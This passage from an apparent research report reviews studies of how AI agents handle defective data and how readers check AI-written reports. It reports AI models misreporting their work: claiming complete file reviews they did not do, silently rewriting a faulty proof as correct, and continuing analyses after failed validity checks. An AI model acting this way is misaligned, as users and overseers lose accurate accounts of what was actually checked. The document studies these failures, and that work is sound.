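Every agent performed worst on faulty data. In one scenario, the agents had to find the most recent figure for India's population, and the tool returned 1.21 billion from the 2011 census instead of about 1.43 billion for 2024. The result included the year, but three of the five agents presented the 2011 count as current. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave 2024 figures.

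Mazumder and Lia found that standard fixes did little for stale data. Having the software repeat a failed call raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Its score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 with every fix they tried, because repeating a call to an outdated database returns the same outdated figure.

Mazumder and Lia wrote the faulty-data scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis. Most of the models were old by July 2026, and with only ten scenarios per fault, a difference of one or two scenarios means little. The pass mark doesn't distinguish an agent that misses a fault from one that finds it and continues without mentioning it. Even so, the gap between categories is large and in the same direction for all five agents.

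### From a stale price to a bad order

Besanson (2026), in *SARC-DQ*, a working paper from July 2026, followed metadata-only defects from the record to their cost in money. The agent's job was to order stock for a single sales period before knowing the demand. Ordering too much leaves unsold goods and ordering too little loses sales, so the best order depends on what each unit costs. In the textbook version of this problem, where unsold goods are worthless, the best order *q* satisfies

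P(demand ≤ *q*) = (*p* − *c*) / *p*

where *p* is the selling price and *c* is the cost of a unit.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A shop sells an item for $10, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. If a unit costs $8, the right side of the formula is 0.2 and the best order is 200 units, with an expected profit of $200. Suppose the record still shows last year's cost of $5. The formula gives 500 units, and at the real cost of $8 that order has an expected loss of $250. The outdated cost looks plausible, but using it lowers the shop's expected profit by $450.

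Besanson compared each episode in which the agent saw wrong data with one that had the same demand but showed the agent the true price. The loss from the defect is the difference in cost between the agent's two orders. Besanson counted a loss as material if it reached half a percent of the cost of the best order.

Besanson ran the task on four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, which costs about 15 times as much. The data had several kinds of defects that Besanson had classed as metadata-only, including stale prices. Haiku made material errors in 60 percent of the affected episodes and Fable in 62 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No model explicitly flagged a problem with the data. The models' expressions of doubt were no better than a coin toss for distinguishing episodes with bad data from clean ones.

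A stale price does more harm to an agent that follows prices well. In the example above, a shop that orders 300 units whatever the cost has an expected profit of $150, which is $50 less than the best order would bring. A wrong price in the records doesn't reduce that profit further. A shop that follows the recorded price makes $200 when the record is right and loses $250 when it is stale.

Besanson calls this the "incompetence shield", and it appeared in a pilot with Claude Sonnet 5. Without an ordering rule, the agent's orders did not respond to the price at all, and the stale price caused no material errors. With the rule, its orders followed the price almost perfectly, and it made material errors in 42 percent of the affected episodes. A formula that used the displayed price without checking it made them in 43 percent.

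A more capable agent is still the better choice when few prices are stale. Without the rule, the agent's orders cost $2,520 more than ideal ones even on clean data. In the invented example, following the price saves money as long as fewer than one price in nine is stale. But an organisation that moves to a more capable agent without improving its records should expect each bad record to do more damage.

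### How much of the silence was built in

Besanson's agents never saw the dates, versions or origins of the prices. Nobody can tell from a plausible price alone that it is four months old, so the design almost guaranteed that the agents would give no warnings and that the four models would have similar error rates. A calculation that used no model, and assumed only that the agent would order sensibly for the displayed price, predicted the error rates to within 1.5 percentage points on average. The experiment shows that a better model can't recover information that someone removed, which is useful to know, but it doesn't test whether models overlook warnings in their data.

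None of the agents volunteered a doubt about the age of its data, though a cautious buyer might have. Their instructions covered how to order and did not mention data quality, so it is unclear whether adding a sentence on the subject would have changed this.

The 60 percent figure also depends on a low threshold for what counts as material. When Besanson raised the threshold in a calculation that closely tracks the agents' results, the error rate fell to as low as 33 percent. The amount of money lost to stale prices is even less certain. In one of the later experiments, the loss averaged $134 per affected episode, with a 95 percent interval from a gain of $32 to a loss of $305.

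Besanson registered four predictions before the main experiments, and only the one about silent errors held as written. Another was that a checker limited to the values would catch one group of defects and miss the other, while an automatic check that also read the metadata would catch both. The detection rates, from 100 affected episodes of each kind, did not follow this pattern exactly.

| Defect | Checker with values only | Check that also reads metadata |
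|---|---|---|
| Stale price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed table structure | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Superseded record | 100% | 100% |
| Sources that contradict each other | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate supplier with conflicting terms | 0% | 0% |
| Silent change of unit | 0% | 0% |
| Plausible outlier | 0% | 0% |

Besanson had classed superseded records as a metadata-only defect, but the checker caught them because it could also see the current records, which disagreed with them. The checker missed every change in the table's structure, even though those changes were visible to it. Whether a defect is caught therefore depends on the defect itself, what else the reader has, and which checks it runs.

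The metadata check missed every change of unit that left the label unchanged, such as a price that switched from per item to per box. Those changes accounted for 83 percent of the money that a perfect check could have saved. As a result, the metadata check recovered none of the total loss, although Besanson had predicted at least 80 percent. Leaving out the unit changes raises the recovered share to 62 percent.

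These results all come from one task, one vendor's models and defects that Besanson planted. Real companies rarely have a clean copy of the data to compare with, so the same losses could go unmeasured for years.

### Showing the model the dates

When old and new values appear together, dates can greatly help a model identify the current one. Murshed gave models the old and new statements of 468 facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for, and asked for the current answer. Without dates, a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, was right 32.7 percent of the time and a larger one, GLM-4.6, 68.4 percent. When Murshed added the year to each statement, they scored 98.3 and 95.7 percent. Adding a year takes almost no work, provided that someone kept it and that it is correct.

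However, those questions asked for the current answer, and a newer statement was available. A single old figure is harder to notice, because the model has to judge from the date alone that it is too old for the purpose. The India scenario was closer to this, and three of the five agents failed it even though the year was visible. In the security study *TRAP* (2026), an agent acted on very stale results in all ten trials when it couldn't see their age, and in six of ten when it could.

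The Wellington review was the harder case because the league tables contained only the old figures. If a model did copy them, even a dated table would have helped only if the model had checked whether the figures could describe the present workforce. A lineage system that kept the year attached to each number would at least have let the model and the person who signed off the report make that check.

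## Whether models report the defects they notice

A model can notice a defect and still leave it out of the report. In the formula above, *r* is the chance that a model reports a defect it has noticed. It is harder to measure than *n* because researchers have to know what the model had found before it wrote the report. Most of the evidence comes from comparing logs of models' work with their finished reports, or cautious source texts with models' summaries.

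### Continuing after a failed check

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models act on the results of their own checks. The benchmark has 97 data-analysis tasks based on 15 industrial cases. In each task, the model has to calculate checks that determine whether the next analysis is valid. For example, engineers test a measuring gauge before they trust its readings, because they can't learn much about a part from a gauge that gives a different reading each time.

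Peng and colleagues compared models at 40 decision points, each with one version in which the data pass a check and one in which they fail it. When the data fail, the model should stop or switch to an analysis that is still valid, and either counts as a correct stop. The passing versions are needed because a model that always stopped would get full marks on a test made up only of failed checks.

The 13 models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, made the right choice 92 percent of the time when they should have continued (95 percent interval, 86 to 97) and 19 percent of the time when they should have stopped (95 percent interval, 8 to 30). No model made the right choice more than 25 percent of the time when it should have stopped.

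In some of the 548 wrong decisions at failed checks, the model had not noticed the failure. It never ran the check in 82 cases, and in many others it recorded a wrong result or none. But in 201 cases the model recorded the right value and still took the wrong route. In 174 of those, the failed check appears before the forbidden analysis in the model's log. Models that recorded the right value stopped correctly in only 71 of 272 cases, or 26 percent.

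The order of entries in the log doesn't prove that a model read the failed result before continuing, because a single script can calculate both numbers at once. But the model did have that result by the time it submitted its report.

Human engineers are not strict about these rules either. In a private collection of 155 real improvement projects, Peng and colleagues found that only 16 of 63 gauge studies applied one of the criteria the benchmark enforces.

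### An inspection that failed its test

In one of the tasks, a factory accepts or rejects circuit boards by eye and must keep its reject rate at or below 2 percent. Here the inspectors are the measuring gauge. To test them, the factory has three inspectors judge the same 20 boards twice and compares their calls with an answer key. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement with the key exceeds chance:

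κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *a* is the share of calls that match the key and *e* is the share that would match by chance. The least accurate inspector matched the key on 72.5 percent of calls, but the published kappa of 0.46 implies that about 49 percent would have matched by chance. The benchmark requires a kappa of at least 0.60, although its instructions don't give the models this threshold.

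The factory then rewrote its criteria for rejecting a board and tested the inspectors again. The lowest kappa was 0.55, so the rewrite had not solved the problem. The model should stop here and recommend checking the boards with an instrument. In a paired version of the task, the second test gives a kappa of 0.94, and the model should go on to analyse the reject rate.

GPT-6 Astra calculated the 0.55 correctly and noted that the new criteria had not made the inspections reliable. It then calculated the reject rate anyway. The inspectors had rejected 125 of 10,000 boards, or 1.25 percent, which appears to meet the 2 percent limit. But if they had passed many bad boards, the true defect rate could be well above 2 percent.

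All 13 models analysed the reject records after the failed test. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions partly encouraged this by including a question about how the reject rate compared with the limit.

Astra's report disclosed the defect, though. It opened by telling the factory not to certify its reject performance, and it presented the later figures as provisional. The benchmark still marks the decision as wrong because it scores the model's calculations, not its written report.

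### From the calculation to the report

Peng and colleagues had three certified experts in industrial quality methods review 60 decisions by 11 of the models to find out how often invalid results end up in reports. The experts estimated that after 47 percent of failed checks (interval 31 to 61 percent), the report relied on invalid evidence, meaning that it drew a conclusion or recommended an action that the failed check ruled out. Of the 32 sampled cases where the model had wrongly continued, 17 led to reports that relied on invalid evidence. In the other 15, the report either withheld the result or used an acceptable alternative.

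The experts judged 50 percent of decisions at failed checks to be correct, compared with 75 percent at passed checks. This 25-point gap is much smaller than the 73-point gap in the automatic scores for the same sample. The experts also found unjustified claims in 30 percent of the reports they sampled from passed checks, so some of the overclaiming does not come from ignoring a failed check.

The 47 percent does not directly give a value for *r*. A report can disclose a failed check and still draw a conclusion from the invalid result, and a careful reader of that report would learn of the defect. The estimate also includes cases where the model never noticed that the check had failed.

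Even when a model includes a warning, it may omit that warning later in the same report. In one report, a model gave a factory process a performance score of 0.60 and warned against treating the unstable data as a single process, but the summary presented the 0.60 as an ordinary finding about long-term performance. In another, a model calculated a score of 2.252137 before establishing whether the measurements were reliable, then made that number the minimum standard for future production. These examples come from an exploratory check in which an AI tool traced results through 40 reports, with no new human review. It found 25 reports that reused a questionable result in another section, 11 of which kept the warning or had another valid basis for the result.

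Another model is not yet a good substitute for expert review in catching such problems. Three models answered the experts' questions about the same sample, and their estimates of how often reports relied on invalid evidence at failed checks ranged from 30 to 72 percent, compared with the experts' unweighted figure of 45 percent.

### Claims to have read everything

A model can also mislead readers about how much of the data it examined. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which tests for this by giving models large sets of files to review. Its five tasks include a security audit, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog of 519 documents. The prompts asked the models to explain how they had scoped their review.

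Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the model saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, the 12 models left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final response misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unread files. These rates apply to demanding reviews, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

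Each task also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while failing.

| What the model did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

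Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that did complete it. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, but their users knew the review was unfinished. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a false claim, because harder tasks could cause both more false claims and more missed defects.

When the model had read all the evidence for a defect, it reported the defect 83.2 percent of the time. It had to notice a defect before reporting it, so *r* must have been at least 83.2 percent in these cases. The published rates also imply that in about four out of five missed defects, the model had not read all the evidence. Failing to report known defects was therefore the smaller problem in these reviews, but the models' main job was to find problems. A model that is turning a payroll into a staffing report may report a smaller share of the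 defects it notices.

Handing parts of a review to subagents, separate agents that report back to the first one, made the models read more. In a further experiment with six models, requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent, but the total number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to about 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

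A model may also silently correct a defect in the data when describing it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model described the faulty step in its correct form, replacing a condition that was too weak with the one the standard argument needs, and didn't mention the change. Smyth and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising a familiar argument and reconstructing it instead of checking the text, but they do not report how often it happened. If a model did the same with a business record, its report would describe the record as it should have been, and a reader could find the error only by opening the original.

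### Caveats lost in summaries

Sometimes the source already contains a warning, and the model only has to keep it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries made findings broader. For example, one study concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The model dropped the dose, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

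Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B contained broad claims more often than the original abstracts did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. In a separate comparison using full medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries experts wrote for other doctors.

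This measure is strict enough to count changing "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening a claim, although few readers would be misled by that change. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested newer models on a related problem, whether they make a text sound more certain when they rewrite it. Most tended to do so. In one case, Qwen3 8B turned a tentative reading of a medical scan into a definite one. With medical texts, the tendency to raise certainty grew by a further 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth rewrite. With scientific texts, most of the change came in the first rewrite. An institutional report may be rewritten several times on its way from an analyst to a board, so small increases in certainty could add up.

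Informal doubts may be the easiest to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones increased slightly or did not change significantly. Many warnings in institutional data are informal, such as a clerk's note that a total "looks a bit off". None of these studies tested such notes, so it is only a reasonable guess that models would lose them too.

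The evidence conflicts on whether removing the randomness from a model's choice of words helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that this cut the odds of a broad claim by 76 percent compared with a common setting. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that it made changes in certainty worse. Both results could be right, because a claim can become broader without becoming more certain. Still, an organisation can't rely on this setting to protect its caveats.

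### Why models leave problems out

One proposed reason models fail to report defects is that training rewards work that looks finished. Developers train models partly by rewarding responses that human or automatic graders score highly. If a grader sees only the final response, a confident claim that the work is complete may score higher than an admission that something is missing.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. The new training was not enough for these tasks, but OpenAI's explanation could still be right, because the training may have been too weak or too narrow.

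Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming. They also suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they claimed to have done. Training would then not have taught models to distinguish between doing the work and claiming to have done it, and their claims would diverge from their work only on longer or more tedious jobs. The experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that graders rewarded false claims. Within both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

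Peters and Chin-Yee similarly suggest that models write broad summaries because human raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers. Their own evidence for this is thin. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, but the Claude models were finished products and did at least as well.

### What instructions change

Asking models to be accurate can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. With that instruction, the share of its summaries that made broad claims exceeded the share of abstracts that did by 4 percentage points, down from 11.

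A model may also continue after a failed check because it assumes that an unfinished project counts as a failure. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding a paragraph that said stopping at a failed check was a complete answer. GPT-6 Astra's correct stops rose from 23 to 79 percent, but its correct continuations fell from 82 to 67 percent. The 82 percent is lower than the 92 percent average given earlier because both continuation figures here include decisions without a paired version. Permission to stop may not explain the whole effect, since the paragraph also said that continuing after a failed check would earn no credit.

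Across all 300 decisions, Astra made about 85 mistakes without the paragraph and about 93 with it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then at these rates permission helps only when more than about 21 percent of checks fail. If wrongly continuing is five times as bad as wrongly stopping, permission helps when more than about 5 percent fail. A hospital might therefore want a model that stops too often, while a firm drafting a routine monthly summary might not.

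The other 12 models stayed below 50 percent correct stops. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17 to 44 percent with no loss of correct continuations, but DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23 percent.

In a follow-up, Peng and colleagues tested Astra and DeepSeek on 32 paired tasks. One version included an instruction stating the general rules, such as showing that a measurement system is acceptable before interpreting its data. Another version added automatic reminders when a value the model had declared failed a check.

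| Model and instruction | Correct stops | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original | 21% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra, permission to stop | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, rules | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra, rules and reminders | 47% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, original | 19% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, permission to stop | 19% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, rules | 44% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, rules and reminders | 49% | 81% |

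The two models seem to fail for different reasons. Astra improved most when it had permission to stop, which is consistent with it trying to finish the project. Permission did not help DeepSeek, but stating the rules more than doubled its correct stops with almost no downside, so it may have had trouble recognising when a rule applied. The same rules halved Astra's correct continuations. An organisation that changes models would therefore need to retest its instructions on both sound and bad data.

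Explaining what a failed check rules out may also help. On 16 life-science tasks with such instructions, three OpenAI models stopped correctly 62 times out of 72. On first attempts, they stopped correctly 20 times out of 24 with these instructions and 17 times with instructions that gave only numerical thresholds. The drop came from a check for ancestry differences between patients and healthy volunteers, where correct stops fell from four out of six to none. The equivalent for a staffing report would be to ask the model to flag old dates and also tell it that figures more than a year old can't support a claim about current staff.

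## How readers check polished and automated reports

When a report omits a source defect, only the reader can still catch it. In the formula, *c* is the chance that the reader does. The worked example used 30 percent for defects omitted by a human analyst and 15 percent for those omitted by an AI. Both values were assumed without evidence.

Readers might check an AI-written report less well because of its polish, meaning its clean grammar, professional wording and tidy formatting, though a consultant can produce the same polish without a model. Readers might also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias is a response to the source rather than the writing, so even a bare number on a screen can trigger it. In November 2025, readers of the Wellington report saw a finished document with Deloitte's name on it, so polish could have affected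 them but automation bias probably didn't. Automation bias would have been more of a risk inside Deloitte, if an analyst accepted a model's figures without checking them.

### Easy reading and belief

People may take processing fluency, the ease with which they read and understand a text, as a sign that the text is true. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements on a white background, some in black type and some in yellow, which is harder to read. People judged the statements in black true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged those in yellow true at about the chance rate.

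According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, later experiments on visual contrast have produced mixed results, whereas repeating a statement has consistently made it seem truer across studies. Repetition is the more worrying effect for institutional reports because a report often gives its main figure in the summary, the body and the conclusions, and news stories then repeat it. Researchers often test repetition with statements that participants know little about, and a councillor reading a headcount may know similarly little about it.

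*Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* describes a related theory that hard-to-read type improves reasoning by making a task feel difficult, so that readers stop relying on intuition and think more carefully. If this were true, an organisation could get its reports checked better by making them harder to read.

The best-known evidence for the theory came from 40 people solving puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a typical puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants solved more puzzles when the font was hard to read.

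*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original experiment on hard-to-read type with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. The combined sample was 7,365 people, according to Collins in *The study that just won't die*. Hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly but didn't help them reason, whatever their cognitive ability.

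Research on memory and comprehension also gives little reason to make text harder to read. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a meta-analysis of 25 articles, with 3,135 participants, that found hard-to-read text had no effect on recall. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, an awkward font made readers less motivated and did not change their comprehension. Making a payroll report harder to read is therefore unlikely to help anyone find a mistake in it.

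These failures do not settle whether polish hides flaws, because a model polishing a draft changes much more than the font. It rewrites sentences, adds headings and replaces plain words with business language.

### Polished drafts and missed flaws

The workplace software company Atlassian ran a more direct test. It recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and kept the answers of 903 after removing suspicious responses. Each reviewed a colleague's draft proposal for reducing the number of requests to an IT help desk. The draft proposed a self-help website but had no strategy for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by website visits instead of the number of requests.

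Atlassian randomly gave each reviewer a rough draft, an AI-polished draft, or the polished draft labelled "Status: Early Draft" with a request for feedback. Reviewers of the unlabelled polished draft were 22 percent less likely than reviewers of the rough draft to notice that the draft lacked a strategy, and 15 percent less likely to notice that it used the wrong measure of success. They were also 18 percent less willing to offer criticism and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised.

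With the label, the share of reviewers who rated the polished draft as highly finalised fell from 37 to 21 percent. The unlabelled share was 2.5 times the share for the rough draft, which implies about 15 percent for the rough draft. Reviewers were also as willing to criticise the labelled draft as the rough one. The label did not make the author look careless, since 69 percent of reviewers thought the labelled draft had taken a lot of effort, compared with 64 percent for the unlabelled one.

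The label and the request for feedback appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Atlassian concludes that the combination almost entirely removed the effect of polish. But its figures for the labelled draft cover perceived effort, finality and willingness to criticise, not how many flaws reviewers found, and reviewers who feel free to criticise a draft may still miss its flaws.

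Processing fluency does not explain the result well, because reviewers read the polished draft 31 percent more slowly and spent 62 percent more time on it. If both figures describe the same reading time, the polished draft was 12 to 24 percent longer, depending on how Atlassian calculated the 31 percent. The extra length could have made the flaws harder to find. Reviewers may also have assumed that someone had already checked a document that looked finished, which would fit the ratings of how final it seemed.

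Atlassian gives only relative changes, so a 22 percent fall could mean that the share of reviewers who noticed the flaw went from 50 to 39 percent, or from 10 to about 8. In the worked example, that fall would lower *c* from 0.30 to about 0.23, and the AI would hide a material defect in 10.7 percent of reports instead of 11.9. An effect of this size from polish would explain less than half of the drop in *c* assumed in the example.

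It isn't clear that the result applies to defects in the source data. Both flaws were in the plan, and a reviewer could find them by thinking about the draft. But an argument based on a headcount that includes vacancies may still be logical, so readers could easily miss the error in a rough draft too. Polish would do more damage if it removed visible warnings, such as a question mark beside a total, but Atlassian did not test that.

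The effect also varied with age and seniority. Reviewers under 30 and entry-level employees noticed far fewer flaws in the polished draft than in the rough one, while managers and people aged 46 or over noticed about as many in both. Board reports have mostly senior readers, who may therefore be less affected by polish, but the study could have missed a modest effect on older readers. Only about 300 people saw each version, perhaps around 100 in each age group. Atlassian also gives no margins of error, and it used a language model to score the written answers.

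A written label such as "2023 figures" gives readers more useful information about provisional numbers in a chart than drawing the bars by hand would, and it takes less effort. Hand-drawn bars could invite questions, just as architects and product designers often present early ideas as rough sketches so that clients feel free to ask for changes. But the bars would be harder to read accurately, and readers would still need some way to find out what was wrong with the numbers.

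### Less checking in everyday use

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary conversations with Claude, the company's language model. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, and 1,209 of them produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. In those conversations, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) and question the model's reasoning (3.1 points). But they were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal, so they weren't careless in general.

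Anthropic suggests that users may question an output less when it looks finished, but it calls the finding correlational. The company did not measure polish or randomly assign users to polished or rough output. People who ask for an artifact may question it less because their work is different. Someone designing a game, for example, has fewer facts to check than someone asking about tax law.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the whole difference. Suppose users check facts in 10 percent of conversations about factual matters and never in conversations about design. If design makes up 40 percent of artifact conversations and 10 percent of the others, users will check facts in 6 percent of artifact conversations and 9 percent of the others. This 3-point gap is close to the real one, even though polish has no effect in the example.

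Anthropic also could not see checks that people made elsewhere, such as running the code or showing a document to a colleague. For an institutional report, those checks may matter more than anything the user types to the model. An analyst who verified a total against the payroll in another window would count as not having checked.

Readers can find it hard to judge whether a fluent text is accurate, even when they are trying to. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to judge fluent summaries, some accurate and some fabricated. Without any further signals, participants gave the fabricated summaries an average rating of 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment tested fabrications rather than defects in sources, and it doesn't show that people would have judged clumsier text better.

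Participants did much better when each summary came with a visual indicator of how much evidence supported it, rating accurate summaries 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones. But the researchers had set the indicator by hand, so it was always right. When they audited an automatic version on 200 AI answers, it was barely better than guessing and would score a sound answer above a false one about 53.5 percent of the time. Readers who trusted the automatic indicator as much as the participants trusted the perfect one would often be misled.

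### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a machine's wrong answer. A manager who assumes that a faulty payroll is sound because an AI-written report contains no warning makes an error of omission. A manager who cuts a post that the organisation needs because the report recommends it makes an error of commission.

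Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested both kinds of error on mammograms. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases in which it raised a false alarm.

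When the AI missed a cancer, the readers usually missed it too. Their median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The AI's false alarms did not, on balance, lead the readers to make more errors. The share of wrongly marked healthy cases that they correctly cleared rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

One possible reason is that the AI scores each mark from 0 to 100, and a low score may reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy patient's mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

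Eye-tracking suggests that readers also searched less thoroughly when the AI missed a cancer, pausing to look at 0.44 points per second compared with 0.47 without AI. That drop is only about 6 percent, so it seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in detection. Readers may also have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, which would be a very high error rate in a real clinic. All ten readers worked without AI first, so the order of the rounds could have affected the results. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience working with AI and that the study covered only one vendor's tool.

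A tool that causes errors of omission can still be worth using. Suppose an AI misses 10 percent of cancers, and using it lowers readers' detection rate for those cancers by 32 percentage points. Readers will still detect more cancers overall if the AI raises their detection rate for the other 90 percent by more than about 3.6 points. In 2025 the Radiological Society of North America announced a study in which AI support improved radiologists' detection of breast cancer. The mammogram experiment shows only what happens when the AI is wrong, so it doesn't establish whether clinics should use it.

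For a report built on bad data, errors of omission are the greater concern. As the previous section explained, models often omit any mention of a defect, and a reader who takes this to mean the data are sound has less reason to look for one.

### Wrong grades and wrong diagnoses

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested errors of commission with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list that marked its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where the student deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student deserved 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked them to grade the exercise themselves.

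When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades ended up further from the fair one if they believed the suggestion came from an AI rather than a human. The gap was 22 percent larger with the AI label after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the average gap was 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 with the human label, a difference of about 14 percent. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

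The teachers also did badly when the suggested grade was labeled as a human's. The suggestion was 3 points off, and although the teachers had a list showing which answers were right, their own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one. The AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3 points to that error. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, whoever supplied it, so a council that replaced an AI's draft figure with a consultant's would still have this problem.

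Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seemed more competent to the teachers, and attribute more than half of the effect to perceived ability. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both versions. They also collected the ratings after the teachers had chosen a grade, so some teachers may have been using the ratings to justify their grades. The evidence that the AI label changed the grades is much stronger than the evidence for why it did.

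Training may not protect people from wrong answers either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

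Physicians who received only sound recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 20. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

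However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference may include a gain from sound advice as well as a loss from flawed advice. The trial shows that even trained physicians did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but it can't show how much harm they would have avoided by working without AI. It also doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

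### Checking emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to checking an institutional report. Its 2,784 US participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from real company reports. Above each table was a value "according to the AI" for a particular year and type of emissions, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers chose these values, so they controlled where the errors were.

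Each person checked ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value. Participants judged about two thirds of these seven correctly, which is not much better than the 57 percent (four of seven) they would have scored by rejecting every value without looking at the table.

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82 percent of values with a mistyped digit and about 77 percent of those copied from the wrong cell of the table, such as the figure for another year. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as company emissions. The Wellington headcount used old figures and also counted vacancies as people. If council officers are anything like these participants, they would be more likely to notice that the figures were old than that they included vacancies, provided that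 the date was visible.

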